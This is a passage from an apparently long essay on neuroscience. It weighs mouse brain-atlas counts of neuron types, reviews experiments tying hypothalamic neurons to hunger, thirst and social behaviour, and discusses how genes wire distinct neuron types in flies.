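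Mouse totals have continued to rise. The Allen Institute's *Consensus Whole Mouse Brain #1* uses the same clustering strategy as Yao and colleagues but reports 6,721 clusters, 26 percent more than they found, and 414 subclasses, up from 338.

### Sampling and rare types

A region can look more diverse because researchers sampled more of its cells, which made them more likely to find its rare types. Macosko has said that his team prioritized sampling the deep regions because it expected to find diversity there, so that expectation could have helped produce the result.

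Yao and colleagues' atlas is a useful check because its sampling favoured the cortex. It has eight times as many excitatory cells from the cortex, hippocampus and olfactory areas as from the midbrain and hindbrain, but only a little over a third as many clusters. Discarding cortical cells to make the samples equal is unlikely to reveal more cortical types. The team also found no correlation across major regions between the number of clusters and the number of neurons profiled, even after correcting for the regions' volume.

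The cortex's advantage is smaller than it looks, though. A type with 1,000 neurons makes up one neuron in 1,000 in a region of 1 million, but only one in 10,000 in a region of 10 million. An atlas then needs ten times as many cells from the larger region to catch the type equally often. Eight times as many cortical cells may therefore give only similar coverage of rare types. The loss of fragile neurons increases the cortex's advantage, however, and Yao and colleagues warn that their atlas may be missing types in the midbrain and hindbrain.

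Langlieb and colleagues estimated that their atlas had reached 90 percent saturation. This sounds as if they had found nine types in ten, but the calculation concerns something narrower. They assumed that there are 19 rare types, each making up 0.0024 percent of the cells, and calculated the chance that an atlas of this size would include at least 81 cells of every one. At that frequency, 4.4 million randomly chosen nuclei would include about 105 of each type on average. The chance of getting at least 81 is then about 99.4 percent for one type. For all 19 it is roughly

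0.994¹⁹ ≈ 0.89,

which is close to the reported figure.

The assumed frequency is that of the rarest type the team had already mapped, so the estimate can't show how many rarer types they missed. The estimate also pools cells from the whole brain, so it would be the same if the cortex were well covered and the medulla poorly covered, or the reverse.

One step in the clustering may have made rare types harder to find in large regions. When the program divided a group of cells, it discarded any new cluster below a minimum size, and this minimum rose with the size of the group. A type with few cells was therefore easier to lose in a very large group of cortical cells than in a smaller group from the hypothalamus. The program discarded about 100,000 nuclei, or 1.6 percent of the total. Many of these may have been damaged or mixed, but they would be enough for 1,000 types of 100 nuclei each, so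 the step could have hidden some real diversity.

A more direct test would take the same share of each region's neurons at random, cluster them, and repeat this with larger and larger samples. If the number of types levelled off in the cortex but kept rising in the midbrain, the atlases would be understating the difference between the two regions. If it kept rising in the cortex too, they might be overstating it. Neither team reports how the number of types changes with sample size in separate regions.

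### Thresholds and pooled nuclei

Both teams used much the same rule to separate clusters across the brain, but a stricter rule would merge more of the deep types than of those in the cortex. The deep types are more closely related to each other, so more of them must lie close to the threshold for separation.

Some of the clusters are probably too fine. A few hundred pairs of clusters differed in fewer than two of the 500 genes that Yao and colleagues measured in brain slices, so the slice data could not distinguish them. Most of these pairs were closely related clusters found in the same places. They are a small fraction of the millions of possible pairs, and some may differ in genes that were not among the 500.

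The contrast persists at the coarser level of subclasses. In the table, the three families from the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain have 73 to 84 subclasses each, compared with 38 for the excitatory neurons of the cortex and its neighbours. The inhibitory family that the cortex shares with the striatum and several other structures has 52. Excessive splitting at the finest level therefore can't account for the whole difference. But the subclass counts may also be biased towards regions that contain many separate nuclei, because subclasses are built from transcription factors, which help to lay out the brain's regions in the embryo, and adjusted by position.

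Two other possible sources of bias are too small to matter. The looser threshold that Yao and colleagues used for some hindbrain neurons added at most 91 clusters to the atlas. Only 26 clusters came mainly or entirely from one sex, although most of these are in the deep brain.

A more serious difficulty is that the hypothalamus and midbrain are collections of nuclei. If each nucleus has a few types of its own, the region will have a high total even though every part of it is simple. Yao and colleagues found some support for this, since individual cortical areas contained more clusters than many of the nuclei in the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. Neighboring cortical areas contain largely the same types, so the total for the cortex grows slowly as more areas are included.

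Zhang and colleagues worked at a much smaller scale, counting the neuronal subclasses among each cell's 50 nearest neighbours. The count was substantially higher in the midbrain, hindbrain and hypothalamus than in most other regions. These regions are also more mixed locally, so pooling isn't the whole explanation. Some of the mixing may come from cells near the border between two nuclei, since a region with many small nuclei has more borders.

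The two results are compatible. Yao and colleagues counted clusters in whole anatomical areas, and a cortical area is often much larger than a nucleus. Zhang and colleagues compared groups of equal size and used the coarser subclasses, so their result depends less on the threshold for defining a cluster. Together, the results suggest that a small piece of the deep brain contains more major kinds of neuron than an equally small piece of cortex, but a cortical area can contain more fine types than a single hypothalamic nucleus.

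### Type numbers against neuron numbers

Chen and Macosko argue that the regions also follow different scaling laws. They plot the number of types in each region of the mouse brain against its number of neurons, which they take from the Blue Brain Cell Atlas. In the steering subsystem, they write, types increase faster than neurons ("superlinear" scaling), while in the learning subsystem they increase more slowly ("sublinear" scaling). Both claims assume a power law,

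T = cNᵏ,

where N is the number of neurons, T is the number of types, and c and k are constants. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line:

log T = log c + k log N.

The exponent k is the slope of the line. If k is 1, a region with ten times as many neurons has ten times as many types. If k is 0.5, it has about three times as many types, and if k is 1.2, about 16 times as many. A slope above 1 means that larger regions have fewer neurons per type.

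Chen and Macosko don't report a fitted value of k or a margin of error for either subsystem. They also don't state in the text how many regions the plot includes. If they used the 12 main regions from Langlieb and colleagues' atlas, the steering subsystem would have only five points, one each for the hypothalamus, pallidum, midbrain, pons and medulla. One unusual region could then change the slope considerably.

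The atlases more clearly support a weaker claim, that deep regions have many types for their number of neurons. This claim requires only a larger c, because one group of regions could have 20 times as many types as another at every size and still have the same slope. Showing that the slopes differ would require comparing small and large regions within each group.

A slope above one would also be surprising, because the deep regions are made up of nuclei. Ten nuclei with 10,000 neurons and 20 types each, and no types in common, would together have 100,000 neurons and 200 types. Both totals are ten times those of one nucleus, so the slope is exactly one. Any shared types would bring it below one. For the slope to exceed one, nuclei in larger regions would need more types per neuron than those in smaller regions, and this ratio could not keep rising indefinitely, because every type needs some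 neurons.

Cortical areas share most of their types, so a low slope for the learning subsystem is plausible, but its value also depends on where anatomists draw boundaries. Plotting the areas separately would give points with similar numbers of types at very different sizes, and a slope close to zero. Plotting the cortex as a single region would remove that pattern.

"Scaling" also suggests growth, as when engineers enlarge an artificial neural network and measure how it improves. But the points in this plot are different parts of one animal's brain, so the plot can't show whether a midbrain would gain neuron types if evolution made it bigger. Comparing the same region in species with brains of different sizes would be a better test.

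## What particular neuron types do in behaviour

A count of neuron types doesn't show what each one does. Researchers have tested a small number of them, mostly in the hypothalamus of mice. Several have strong and fairly specific effects on behaviour, but their effects on motivation are harder to establish, because a mouse that eats when an experimenter stimulates its neurons might be hungry or might only be making the movements of eating.

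### How researchers link a type to a behaviour

The simplest method uses an activity marker such as c-Fos, a gene that strongly active neurons switch on. A researcher can let a mouse fight or mate, slice its brain soon afterwards and see which types contain c-Fos RNA. This covers thousands of neurons at once and leaves the mouse free to behave naturally. However, it misses neurons that the behaviour silenced, it can miss weak activity, and it doesn't separate causes from consequences. A neuron active during parenting might drive the mouse to care for its pups, or might only respond to their smell.

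Recordings show when neurons fire during a behaviour, but not whether their firing causes the behaviour. In calcium imaging, neurons make a protein that glows more brightly when they are active, and a microscope detects the glow through a thin lens in the brain. This reveals both rises and falls in activity, often within a second. A simpler version, fibre photometry, measures the combined glow of many neurons, so opposite responses from two groups can cancel out.

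Researchers test whether a neuron type causes a behaviour by switching it on or off. They insert a gene that becomes active only in neurons expressing a chosen marker gene. In optogenetics, the inserted gene encodes a light-sensitive channel, so light from an optical fibre makes the neurons fire. In chemogenetics, it encodes a receptor for a drug that has little other effect. If switching on a type makes a mouse drink, its activity is enough to cause drinking under those conditions. But light makes all the targeted neurons it reaches fire together, in a pattern that may never occur naturally. If silencing the type prevents drinking, the behaviour depends on it, though perhaps indirectly.

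The brain can also compensate for lost neurons. *Hunger and Satiety Gauge Reward Sensitivity*, a review, reports that adult mice starve to death after researchers destroy their AgRP neurons, but mice that lose these neurons as newborns eat almost normally. Researchers who had tested only newborns would probably have concluded that the neurons hardly matter. Feeding depends more on the neurons than on AgRP itself, since deleting the gene for AgRP has little effect, even when researchers also delete the gene for NPY, another appetite-stimulating molecule the neurons make.

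When doctors electrically stimulate the deep brain, patients may report shame or despair, so activity in these regions can change feelings as well as behaviour. But the current affects every kind of neuron near the electrode, and fibres passing by, so doctors can't attribute a feeling to one neuron type.

Researchers can test in several ways whether a mouse likes or dislikes the activity of a neuron type. They can turn on the light whenever the mouse enters one side of a box and see whether it comes to prefer or avoid that side. They can also pair the light with a flavour, or provide a lever that either starts or stops the light. The lever is the most demanding test because the mouse has to learn an action and keep repeating it.

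None of these methods alone shows that a type's role is innate. In Middlebrooks's interview *Ann Kennedy explains the theoretical neuroscience of survival behaviors* (2025), Kennedy, a neuroscientist at Scripps Research, says that circuits in the deep brain also need experience to finish wiring, although they tend to produce the same drives and behaviours in every animal. She describes mice that developed without a cortex or hippocampus and learned poorly, but could still groom, mate, fight and escape from threats. These behaviours therefore don't depend on the largest parts of the learning subsystem.

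### AgRP neurons and hunger

AgRP neurons become more active when a mouse goes without food, and stimulating them makes a well-fed mouse eat voraciously. When researchers recorded these neurons in awake mice, they found that activity fell within seconds of the mouse seeing or smelling food, often before the first bite. This complicated the simple explanation of hunger, because it was hard to see how neurons that become less active at the start of a meal could drive the eating that follows.

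Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, tested whether the effect of AgRP neurons on feeding outlasts their activity. They stimulated these neurons with light for an hour in well-fed mice with no food available, then turned off the light and provided food. The mice ate nearly as much as they did after a night without food. Even one minute of stimulation raised their intake from 0.14 to 0.34 grams. The effect levelled off at about 30 minutes of stimulation, and waiting 30 minutes after stimulation to provide food reduced it only modestly.

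Stimulating AgRP neurons also made the mice work for food. After an hour of stimulation, they pressed a food lever 223 times on average, even though each pellet required more presses than the last. They pressed a second lever, which did nothing, only 28 times. Lever pressing is learned, so AgRP neurons can't be producing it by triggering an inherited sequence of movements. They put the mouse into a state that lasts for tens of minutes and motivates it to work for food, as one would expect of a drive.

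Researchers have disagreed more about whether that state is pleasant. In *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal*, Betley, Xu and colleagues (2015) found signs that it is mildly unpleasant. They gave well-fed mice two calorie-free flavoured gels and stimulated the neurons while the mice ate one of them. The mice came to like that flavour less. When the researchers silenced the neurons in hungry mice, the mice came to like the accompanying flavour more. Over several sessions, mice also learned to avoid the side of a box where light stimulated the neurons.

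The unpleasantness of AgRP stimulation is limited. A drug that causes nausea makes mice avoid whatever they have just tasted, but AgRP stimulation didn't make them avoid a new taste. The mice also didn't learn to press a lever or poke their noses into a port to stop the stimulation, and Chen and colleagues likewise failed to train mice to do this.

Chen and colleagues gave mice a lever that turned on their AgRP neurons. Mice that had food during training pressed it eagerly, and kept doing so in a later session without food. Mice trained without food barely pressed it, although they should have if the activity were rewarding in itself. The researchers concluded that AgRP neurons make food more rewarding, and that the first group had learned to associate the stimulation with rewarding food.

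Chen and colleagues' flavour experiment also had the opposite result from Betley and colleagues'. Mice were stimulated for 30 minutes before they were given a calorie-free gel that they had initially liked less, and that gel became their favourite. The review *Obesity* suggests that the two groups' findings may differ depending on whether food is available. Timing probably matters as well, since the mice in both flavour experiments had gel to eat. Betley and colleagues kept the stimulating light on while the mice ate, so eating brought no relief, whereas Chen and colleagues turned it off beforehand, much as the sight of food normally quiets the neurons.

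Another of Betley and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. Well-fed mice pressed a lever for food while the light stayed on regardless of how much they ate. In the first session they worked about as hard as hungry mice, but by the fifteenth they pressed little more than they did without the light. They still ate freely available food as eagerly as before, so they had not lost interest in food or stopped responding to the light. Apparently, they would no longer work hard for food that never relieved their hunger.

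AgRP activity therefore seems to affect the reward function by being slightly aversive while it lasts and by raising the value of food. A drop in this activity may also help mice learn where food is. Betley and colleagues found that hungry mice came to prefer places where the neurons had been silent, and *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* links a brief drop in their activity to learning about a particular setting.

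### Thirst neurons

The subfornical organ is a small structure near the hypothalamus, outside the blood–brain barrier, so its neurons can monitor the blood directly. Oka, Ye and Zuker (2015), in *Thirst driving and suppressing signals encoded by distinct neural populations*, found two groups of neurons there, one that drives thirst and one that suppresses it. Stimulating the first group, which is excitatory, made mice drink in more than 90 percent of trials, even when they had already had as much water as they wanted. A mouse could drink nearly 8 percent of its body weight within 15 minutes, equivalent to about 5.6 litres for a 70-kilogram person.

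According to The Jackson Laboratory's *Specific Neural Populations Drive the Instinct of Thirst* (2015), the light made mice drink water but not honey, glycerol or oil. The second group of neurons is inhibitory. The Kavli Foundation's *Brain's On-Off Thirst Switch Identified* reports that dehydrated mice stopped drinking immediately when the researchers stimulated these neurons.

Unlike AgRP neurons, thirst neurons have no lasting effect once stimulation ends. Oka and colleagues found that mice stopped drinking within a few seconds of the stimulating light going off, and that stimulation without water did not affect later drinking, even if water arrived seconds afterwards. Chen and colleagues confirmed this when they compared the two systems. Their mice licked a water spout 508 times during stimulation, against 3 times for controls, but an hour of stimulation beforehand did not change how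 much they drank. The two drives therefore work on very different timescales, which a single general rule for bodily needs would not have predicted.

The neurons that drive thirst and hunger also differ in how unpleasant their activity is. In *The Forebrain Thirst Circuit Drives Drinking through Negative Reinforcement* (Leib, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2017), mice received continuous stimulation and could press a lever to interrupt it. They pressed 169 times on average to pause stimulation of neurons in the subfornical organ and 134 times for those in a similar structure nearby. They pressed 850 times for neurons in the median preoptic nucleus, which receives signals from both. Mice would not press the lever to pause stimulation of AgRP neurons, which drive hunger. Thirst therefore seems to motivate drinking at least partly because the mouse wants the thirst to end.

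Leib and colleagues then stimulated the fibres of the median preoptic neurons in three of the regions they reach, and the mice drank heavily in each case. In the paraventricular nucleus and the lateral hypothalamus, stimulation also raised blood pressure and made mice avoid the side of the box where they received it. In a part of the thalamus, it did neither. Drinking can therefore occur without detectable discomfort. The pathway to the thalamus may produce only the act of drinking, or it may make water more attractive without making the mouse feel worse, and an avoidance test would not detect that attraction.

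The neuron types involved in thirst are harder to count than the term "thirst neuron" suggests. Leib and colleagues used the marker gene *Adcyap1* to target neurons in the median preoptic nucleus. There, 81 percent of the neurons that responded to a salt injection expressed the gene, but only 60 percent of the neurons that expressed the gene responded to salt. Stanford researchers sequenced the neurons active during dehydration in the same nucleus and found a single excitatory type, according to the abstract reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Uncovering the Neurons That Drive Thirst*.

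Other types stop thirst or distinguish between forms of it. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reports that stimulating a group of neurons in the median preoptic nucleus almost completely stopped dehydrated mice from drinking, while silencing the group led mice to drink more salt water than usual. Matsuda, Hiyama and colleagues (2020) identified neurons in the subfornical organ that suppress drinking persistently and others that suppress it briefly (*Distinct CCK-positive SFO neurons are involved in persistent or transient suppression*).

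Animals also have two kinds of thirst. Concentrated blood makes them seek pure water, while a loss of body fluid makes them seek both water and salt. NeuWrite West's *The different thirst neurons (and why we sometimes prefer water over Gatorade)* describes separate groups of neurons that respond to one kind, the other or both. An everyday drive can thus involve half a dozen or more neuron types, which detect the need, end the drinking or affect what the animal looks for. That is more machinery than a single reward for water would require, though each type isn't a separate drive.

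### Parenting, mating and aggression

The preoptic region at the front of the hypothalamus contributes to several social behaviours and to thirst, sleep and body temperature. Moffitt, Bambah-Mukku and colleagues (2018), in *Molecular, spatial, and functional single-cell profiling of the hypothalamic preoptic region*, found about 70 clusters of neurons there. To see which were active in social behaviour, they let mice care for pups, mate or fight, then measured c-Fos and 155 other genes in more than 500,000 of their cells.

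Only a few clusters stood out in each behaviour. Cluster I-14 was the most strongly activated in every group that cared for pups (virgin females, mothers and fathers). It did not stand out in virgin male mice, which attack pups. Cluster I-15 was active after mating, more so in females than in males.

A third cluster, I-16, was active in virgin males that attacked pups, males that fought other males, females that mated and fathers that looked after their young. Naming a neuron type after one behaviour is therefore risky. I-16 might contribute to arousal or another process that these situations share. Moffitt and colleagues suggest that in fathers, other circuits may block its effect on aggression.

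Many other clusters each contained a few active neurons, which together made up a substantial part of the activity. These neurons might play a secondary role in the behaviour, or they might respond to the sights, smells and exertion that come with it.

The experiment did not switch any cluster on or off, so it doesn't show whether activity in I-14 makes pups rewarding, makes the mouse retrieve them or does something else. Earlier experiments had established that preoptic neurons expressing galanin, a signalling molecule, play a role in parenting. But Moffitt and colleagues found galanin in seven clusters by sequencing and in ten by imaging, and only one of these was active in both male and female parenting. A researcher who stimulates "galanin neurons" may therefore be stimulating several types with different functions. Similarly, biologists had identified warmth-detecting neurons by two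 genes that turned out to mark 14 clusters, only one of which was in the right place.

The preoptic region also seems to contain neurons for a purely social need. In 2025 Catherine Dulac's laboratory described two groups of neurons there in mice. One is active during isolation and the other when an isolated mouse rejoins its companions, an arrangement that resembles hunger and fullness.

### Why a mouse stops eating

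A mouse may eat less because it is full, feels sick or is afraid. Food intake alone can't distinguish these causes, so the tests of preference and avoidance are particularly useful.

The nucleus of the solitary tract, in the medulla, receives signals from the gut. *Appetite controlled by a cholecystokinin nucleus of the solitary tract to hypothalamus* reports that some neurons there suppress appetite through their fibres to the paraventricular nucleus of the hypothalamus. When light stimulated these fibres on one side of a box, well-fed mice neither preferred nor avoided that side. Hungry mice preferred it, and in a maze without food they sought out the arm where the light came on. The stimulation seems to attract hungry mice because it relieves their hunger.

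Another pathway reduces eating in a much less pleasant way. In *Identification of a neurocircuit underlying regulation of feeding by stress-related emotional responses*, researchers used light to stimulate fibres from the paraventricular nucleus to the septum, a region in the forebrain. The light was delivered on only one side of a box, which was also the only side with food. Mice that had gone 12 hours without food avoided that side so strongly that they ate nothing. Measuring only food intake would have suggested that these neurons make a mouse feel full.

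The best-known source of nausea is the area postrema, a small structure in the medulla that detects toxins in the blood. Sickness from a toxin teaches an animal to avoid the flavour that came before it, often after a single experience. Stimulating AgRP neurons did not produce this kind of aversion, so the brain seems to have more than one type of penalty for bodily discomfort, with different effects on learning.

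Neighbouring neurons in the paraventricular nucleus can have opposite effects on feeding. In *A spatial and projection-based transcriptomic atlas of paraventricular hypothalamic cell types*, Resch, Li and colleagues (2025) describe two groups of neurons that reduce feeding through the same region of the brainstem. Silencing both groups makes mice fatter than silencing either one, so they are not simply duplicates. Another group in the nucleus increases hunger by exciting AgRP neurons.

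### Combinations of types

These cases might suggest that each type serves one need, an arrangement neuroscientists call a labelled line. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral state coding by molecularly defined paraventricular hypothalamic cell type ensembles*, tested this by recording many types at once. They imaged neurons in the paraventricular nucleus of three mice over ten days. The mice ate when hungry, drank when thirsty, ate tasty food when full, experienced a cue they had learned to fear, and received hormones that signal hunger or plentiful energy. The team then removed the brains, found the same neurons in slices and measured which marker genes they expressed. This gave them the gene expression of 319 neurons and the activity of those neurons in 11 behavioural states.

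A labelled-line neuron would respond in one state and no other. When the researchers compared only a few states, they found neurons that seemed to fit this description. When they compared more than six, they no longer found selective neurons for every state. Many experiments that assign a function to a neuron type have covered only a few behaviours, so some of those types may be less specialised than they appear.

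Neurons of the same type tended to respond alike, but a single type could respond in several states. One type, which strongly expressed *Crh*, a gene for a stress hormone, became active both when mice ate and when they encountered a fear cue. It may signal that something important is happening, whether good or bad. Neurons of another type responded fairly uniformly to a hunger hormone, but their responses to the fear cue varied greatly.

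Combinations of types carried much more information. When Xu and colleagues took one neuron from each of ten types, a program identified the mouse's state with 93 percent accuracy, compared with about 9 percent for random guessing among 11 states. The program did significantly worse when the researchers grouped the neurons at random instead of by type.

The *Crh* neurons also show how averaging can mislead. Earlier photometry studies had found that eating inhibits them, but Xu and colleagues found that eating excited the neurons with high *Crh* expression and inhibited others with low expression. The low-expression neurons are more common in the middle of the nucleus, where most of the photometry recordings were made.

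This is good evidence against one type per state in this nucleus, but it doesn't rule out specialised types for broad drives. Several of the 11 states were phases of the same activity, such as the period just after the food or water was taken away, and nobody would expect a dedicated type for each. But grouping similar states did not help the labelled-line model. The virus that made neurons glow also didn't work in the neurons that release oxytocin and vasopressin, which are among the nucleus's best-known specialised types. A program could identify a state from these neurons, but that doesn't show that the rest of the brain does so in the same way.

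If the brain does use combinations, the number of types is a poor guide to the number of states it can represent. Ten types that could each be either active or quiet would allow

2¹⁰ = 1,024

different patterns. The real number would be much smaller, since types tend to rise and fall together, but it could still exceed ten.

Electrical recordings from single neurons along the whole length of the medial hypothalamus support a similar conclusion. The recordings were made while animals engaged in a range of social behaviours and defended themselves against a predator. Social and defensive behaviours activated different sets of neurons, but each set extended across three or four neighbouring nuclei. Individual neurons usually responded to a mixture of behaviours. The average activity of a nucleus rose at the start of every behaviour, so it was a poor indicator of any one of them.

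Such probes don't normally show which genes a neuron expresses, so these results are clearer evidence against each behaviour having its own nucleus than against each having its own neuron type. A type can extend across several nuclei. About half of Moffitt and colleagues' clusters, including I-14, occupied two to four nuclei, which were often adjacent.

Different neuron types can also produce the same behaviour. In larval zebrafish, several hypothalamic types that release different peptides produce the same defensive response. Counting these types would overestimate how many responses the fish has.

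In aggression, the level of activity can matter as well as which neurons are active. Middlebrooks and Kennedy discuss experiments in which light directed at the lower outer part of the ventromedial hypothalamus made mice attack. Kennedy calls such stimulation an "optogenetic hammer", but points out that it still produces a complex attack that the mouse guides by sight. The activity of the whole population in this region rises as the mouse becomes more aggressive, so a single population can produce behaviour from mild interest to attack without a separate neuron type for each stage.

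### Where the neurons send their signals

A neuron type's effects also depend on which regions its fibres reach. Littleton and colleagues describe a project that traced the outgoing fibres of 7,180 hypothalamic neurons in male mice, selected because they expressed at least one of 16 genes for signalling molecules. Their routes fell into 31 patterns. Fifteen mainly reached the forebrain, including the cortex, striatum and other parts of the hypothalamus, and 16 mainly reached the midbrain, pons and medulla. Most patterns were more common in particular nuclei and in neurons with particular signalling molecules.

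AgRP neurons and many others send fibres to several regions. This complicates experiments that stimulate a neuron's fibres in one region, because the signal can travel backwards along a fibre and out through the neuron's other branches.

Chen and colleagues used light to stimulate the fibres of AgRP neurons for an hour before food was available. This raised later intake from 0.11 to 0.55 grams when they lit the fibres in the paraventricular nucleus, from 0.14 to 0.38 grams in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, and from 0.21 to 0.60 grams in the lateral hypothalamus. They took this to mean that each pathway alone is enough to produce lasting hunger, since earlier research suggested that most AgRP neurons have only one main target. If many of the neurons branch, some of the effect may have come from other targets. Branching could also make the differences that Leib and colleagues found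 between thirst pathways look smaller, but it would be unlikely to create them.

Littleton and colleagues describe another experiment that used a virus to trace the neurons that send signals directly to AgRP neurons, and identified 14 types. One of these inhibits AgRP neurons and reduces feeding. It also responds to the obesity drug liraglutide and contributes to the weight loss the drug causes. These 14 types are probably a better guide to the complexity of hunger than the single AgRP type, although some may carry information about the surroundings or the time of day.

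### How many types researchers have tested

Even in well-studied regions, researchers know the function of only a minority of neuron types. Moffitt and colleagues name at least 12 preoptic clusters, about 17 percent of the total, that were unusually active during parenting, mating or aggression. This is evidence that the clusters are involved in those behaviours, but it does not show what they do. One further cluster appears to detect warmth.

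The paraventricular nucleus is better understood. Resch and colleagues sorted its excitatory neurons into 20 clusters by sequencing and 26 by imaging. Six of the 20 release hormones whose effects on the body are well known. Among the neurons that signal to other parts of the brain, researchers had already used at least six marker genes to pick out groups and test their functions, mostly in feeding and energy use. But Resch and colleagues warn that these genes are expressed in several subpopulations, so it is often unclear which subpopulation was responsible. The feeding neurons they tested themselves express another gene, *Brs3*.

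For the deep brain as a whole, only a rough estimate is possible. Yao and colleagues' families for the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain have 3,875 clusters between them. Suppose that researchers have stimulated or silenced between 50 and 200 of these precisely enough to attribute an effect to one cluster. The upper figure is probably generous, because most experiments rely on a single marker gene. The share with a tested function would then be

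50/3,875 ≈ 1.3 percent to 200/3,875 ≈ 5.2 percent.

A looser standard gives a much higher figure. If each of those experiments had used a gene that marks ten clusters, as galanin does in the preoptic region, they would have reached 500 to 2,000 clusters, or 13 to 52 percent, with no overlap between experiments. The actual experiments overlap a great deal because many laboratories study the same few types. The three families also have only 232 subclasses, so experiments on 50 different subclasses would cover more than a fifth of them.

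Researchers chose to test AgRP neurons and thirst neurons because they already had reasons to connect them with eating and drinking, so the tested types are not a random sample. Untested types are probably less likely to affect motivation so strongly, and many may adjust breathing, posture or blood pressure instead.

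## Why inherited wiring needs distinct neuron types

In *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (December 2025), Marblestone, who heads the research organisation Convergent Research, described the thousands of unusual neurons in the steering subsystem. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel then asked him why each separate reward would need a different cell type. Marblestone guessed that one type might serve the reflex of flinching from a spider and another the expectation of tasting salt.

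He answered by comparing the two subsystems. The learning subsystem can start with a fairly repetitive structure because experience then changes the synapses, the contacts through which neurons pass signals. Adding more of this structure is like adding layers to an artificial neural network, which takes hardly any new code. But a rule for flinching has to connect the neurons that detect something small and dark scuttling towards the body to the neurons that produce the flinch, and it has to do so before the animal has ever met a spider. Patel asked whether a special cell type was the only way to do this. Marblestone said that evolution needs either special types or some other special wiring rule. He thinks the two neurons most likely carry different receptors and proteins that make them form a synapse when they touch.

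Only some of an animal's connections would need distinct neuron types. In Byrnes's theory, as Marblestone explains it, part of the amygdala, a forebrain region involved in fear, learns to predict the flinch from whatever the cortex was representing just beforehand. After enough learning, the word "spider" can trigger the reaction. No gene has to mark the neurons that respond to that word, because their connection to the flinch is learned. But the flinch neurons, which provide the training signal, must already be connected to something that detects spiders.

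Patrick Mineault, a computational neuroscientist, sympathised with Patel's confusion. In a 2026 essay excerpted in Lifeboat Foundation's *Cell types*, he writes that he once considered cell types an "implementation detail", but began to change his mind after talking to Marblestone, Byrnes, Zador and others. He starts from a point made by Andrew Barto, who helped to develop reinforcement learning, that all primary rewards arise inside the animal. A steak is rewarding only because brain circuits give a positive value to fat, salt and warmth. Money gets its value only from what people have learned to associate with it. If the primary rewards are inherited, the circuits that produce them must be too. Patel's question then becomes how a genome can specify connections.

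### From the embryo to the synapse

Researchers understand this process best in the fruit fly, whose visual system has about 200 neuron types. A neuron's identity there depends first on where and when it was born. Özel, Skok Gibbs and colleagues (2022), in *Coordinated control of neuronal differentiation and wiring by sustained transcription factors*, describe three influences on one large group of these neurons. The tissue that produces them has at least eight regions, which differ in their transcription factors and chemical signals. Stem cells in this tissue then express at least 11 more transcription factors in sequence, so neurons born early and late start with different ones. Finally, each pair of sister neurons exchanges a signal that sends the two down different paths. If every combination produced a different neuron, there would be

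8 × 11 × 2 = 176

kinds. Some combinations may never occur or may give the same result, but a few signals can clearly distinguish a large number of cells.

Birth order also matters in the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord. MRC LMB's *Fly cell atlas reveals hidden rules of brain development* covers more than 450,000 cells from this tissue. The same 17 transcription factors marked birth order in neurons from every stem cell lineage, and altering one of them changed the neurons' shape and gene expression. Vertebrates have a similar system. *A shared transcriptional code orchestrates temporal patterning of the central nervous system* (Sagner, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) identifies sets of transcription factors that mark when a neuron was born and others that reflect where it was born. *Transcription factors define the neuroanatomical organization of the medullary reticular formation* (Gray,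 2013) examines a part of the medulla, in the brainstem, that is involved in breathing, blood vessel tone and pain. Neurons in the hindbrain come from separate zones of the embryo with different transcription factors, and they differ in their transmitters and connections.

Most of the early factors in the fly's visual system disappear once a neuron is born, so other factors have to maintain its identity. Özel and colleagues searched for transcription factors that stay on from early development to adulthood. Each of 174 clusters had its own combination, averaging ten factors from a pool of 95. The team then tried to convert one type into another by changing a single factor, Pdm3, which Tm2 neurons keep but three closely related types do not, although the four share most of their other factors. When the team reduced Pdm3 in Tm2 neurons, 65 percent of those it could still identify took on the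 shape of Tm4 neurons. When it added Pdm3 to Tm4 and Tm6 neurons, they became almost identical to natural Tm2 neurons, differing in the activity of only 34 genes, whereas Tm2 and Tm4 normally differ in more than 700.

The lasting factors switch on the genes a neuron needs for its work, and the same factors can control both its connections and its signals. Adding the factor Vsx1 to one type of visual neuron gave it the shape of another type, greatly reduced a protein needed to release transmitters such as dopamine, and changed which receptors the neuron made. Around the time synapses begin to form, the lasting factors and a hormone together switch on a large set of surface proteins that differs between neuron types.

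Those surface proteins help guide the axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, and select the cells it connects to. Some make two cells stick together when they meet, and others make them pull apart. Biologists usually find that removing one protein has only a partial effect, because several do overlapping jobs.

Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rewiring an olfactory circuit by altering cell-surface combinatorial code*, changed several cell-surface molecules at once. A fly has about 50 types of smell receptor neuron, and each type connects to its own type of projection neuron, which passes the signal on. The researchers chose receptor neurons that detect a male pheromone and normally discourage males from courting each other. They tried to connect these to projection neurons that encourage courtship in response to a different pheromone.

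Changing one protein at a time had little effect, so the team changed five together in the receptor neurons. They added two that would repel the old partner, reduced one that repelled the new partner, and reduced two that helped attach the neurons to the old partner but had no match on the new one. Nearly all the axons switched to the new partner. The projection neurons that encourage courtship now responded to the male pheromone, and the altered males courted other males much more. They courted virgin females, which don't carry the pheromone, about as much as before.

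This is strong evidence for Marblestone's mechanism. Changing five surface proteins connected the smell to a circuit with the opposite effect, so the flies did not have to learn a new meaning for it. The team also redirected a second type of receptor neuron to three different partners, although in two of these cases only somewhat more than half of the axons switched.

### A detector for looming shadows

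The fly also has a circuit for escaping from an approaching object. About 100 neurons on each side of its brain, called LPLC2 neurons, detect expanding dark shapes. They connect to the giant fibre, a neuron that triggers a fast takeoff. In *Molecular gradients shape synaptic specificity of a visuomotor transformation*, Dombrovski, Zang and colleagues (2025) identified some of the molecules responsible for this connection. LPLC2 neurons carry a surface protein called Dpr13, which binds to another protein, DIP-ε, on the giant fibre. Flies without DIP-ε had about a tenth of the normal overlap between the two kinds of neuron and made far fewer fast takeoffs. Restoring DIP-ε only in the giant fibre brought the overlap back to normal.

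A simplified circuit shows why such molecules have to differ. Suppose that an animal has a looming-shadow detector, L, whose axons can reach both an escape centre, E, and a feeding centre, F. L should connect to E and avoid F. Let m(X) be the set of surface molecules on a group of neurons X, and suppose that the chance of a connection from X to Y depends only on those molecules:

P(X → Y) = f(m(X), m(Y)).

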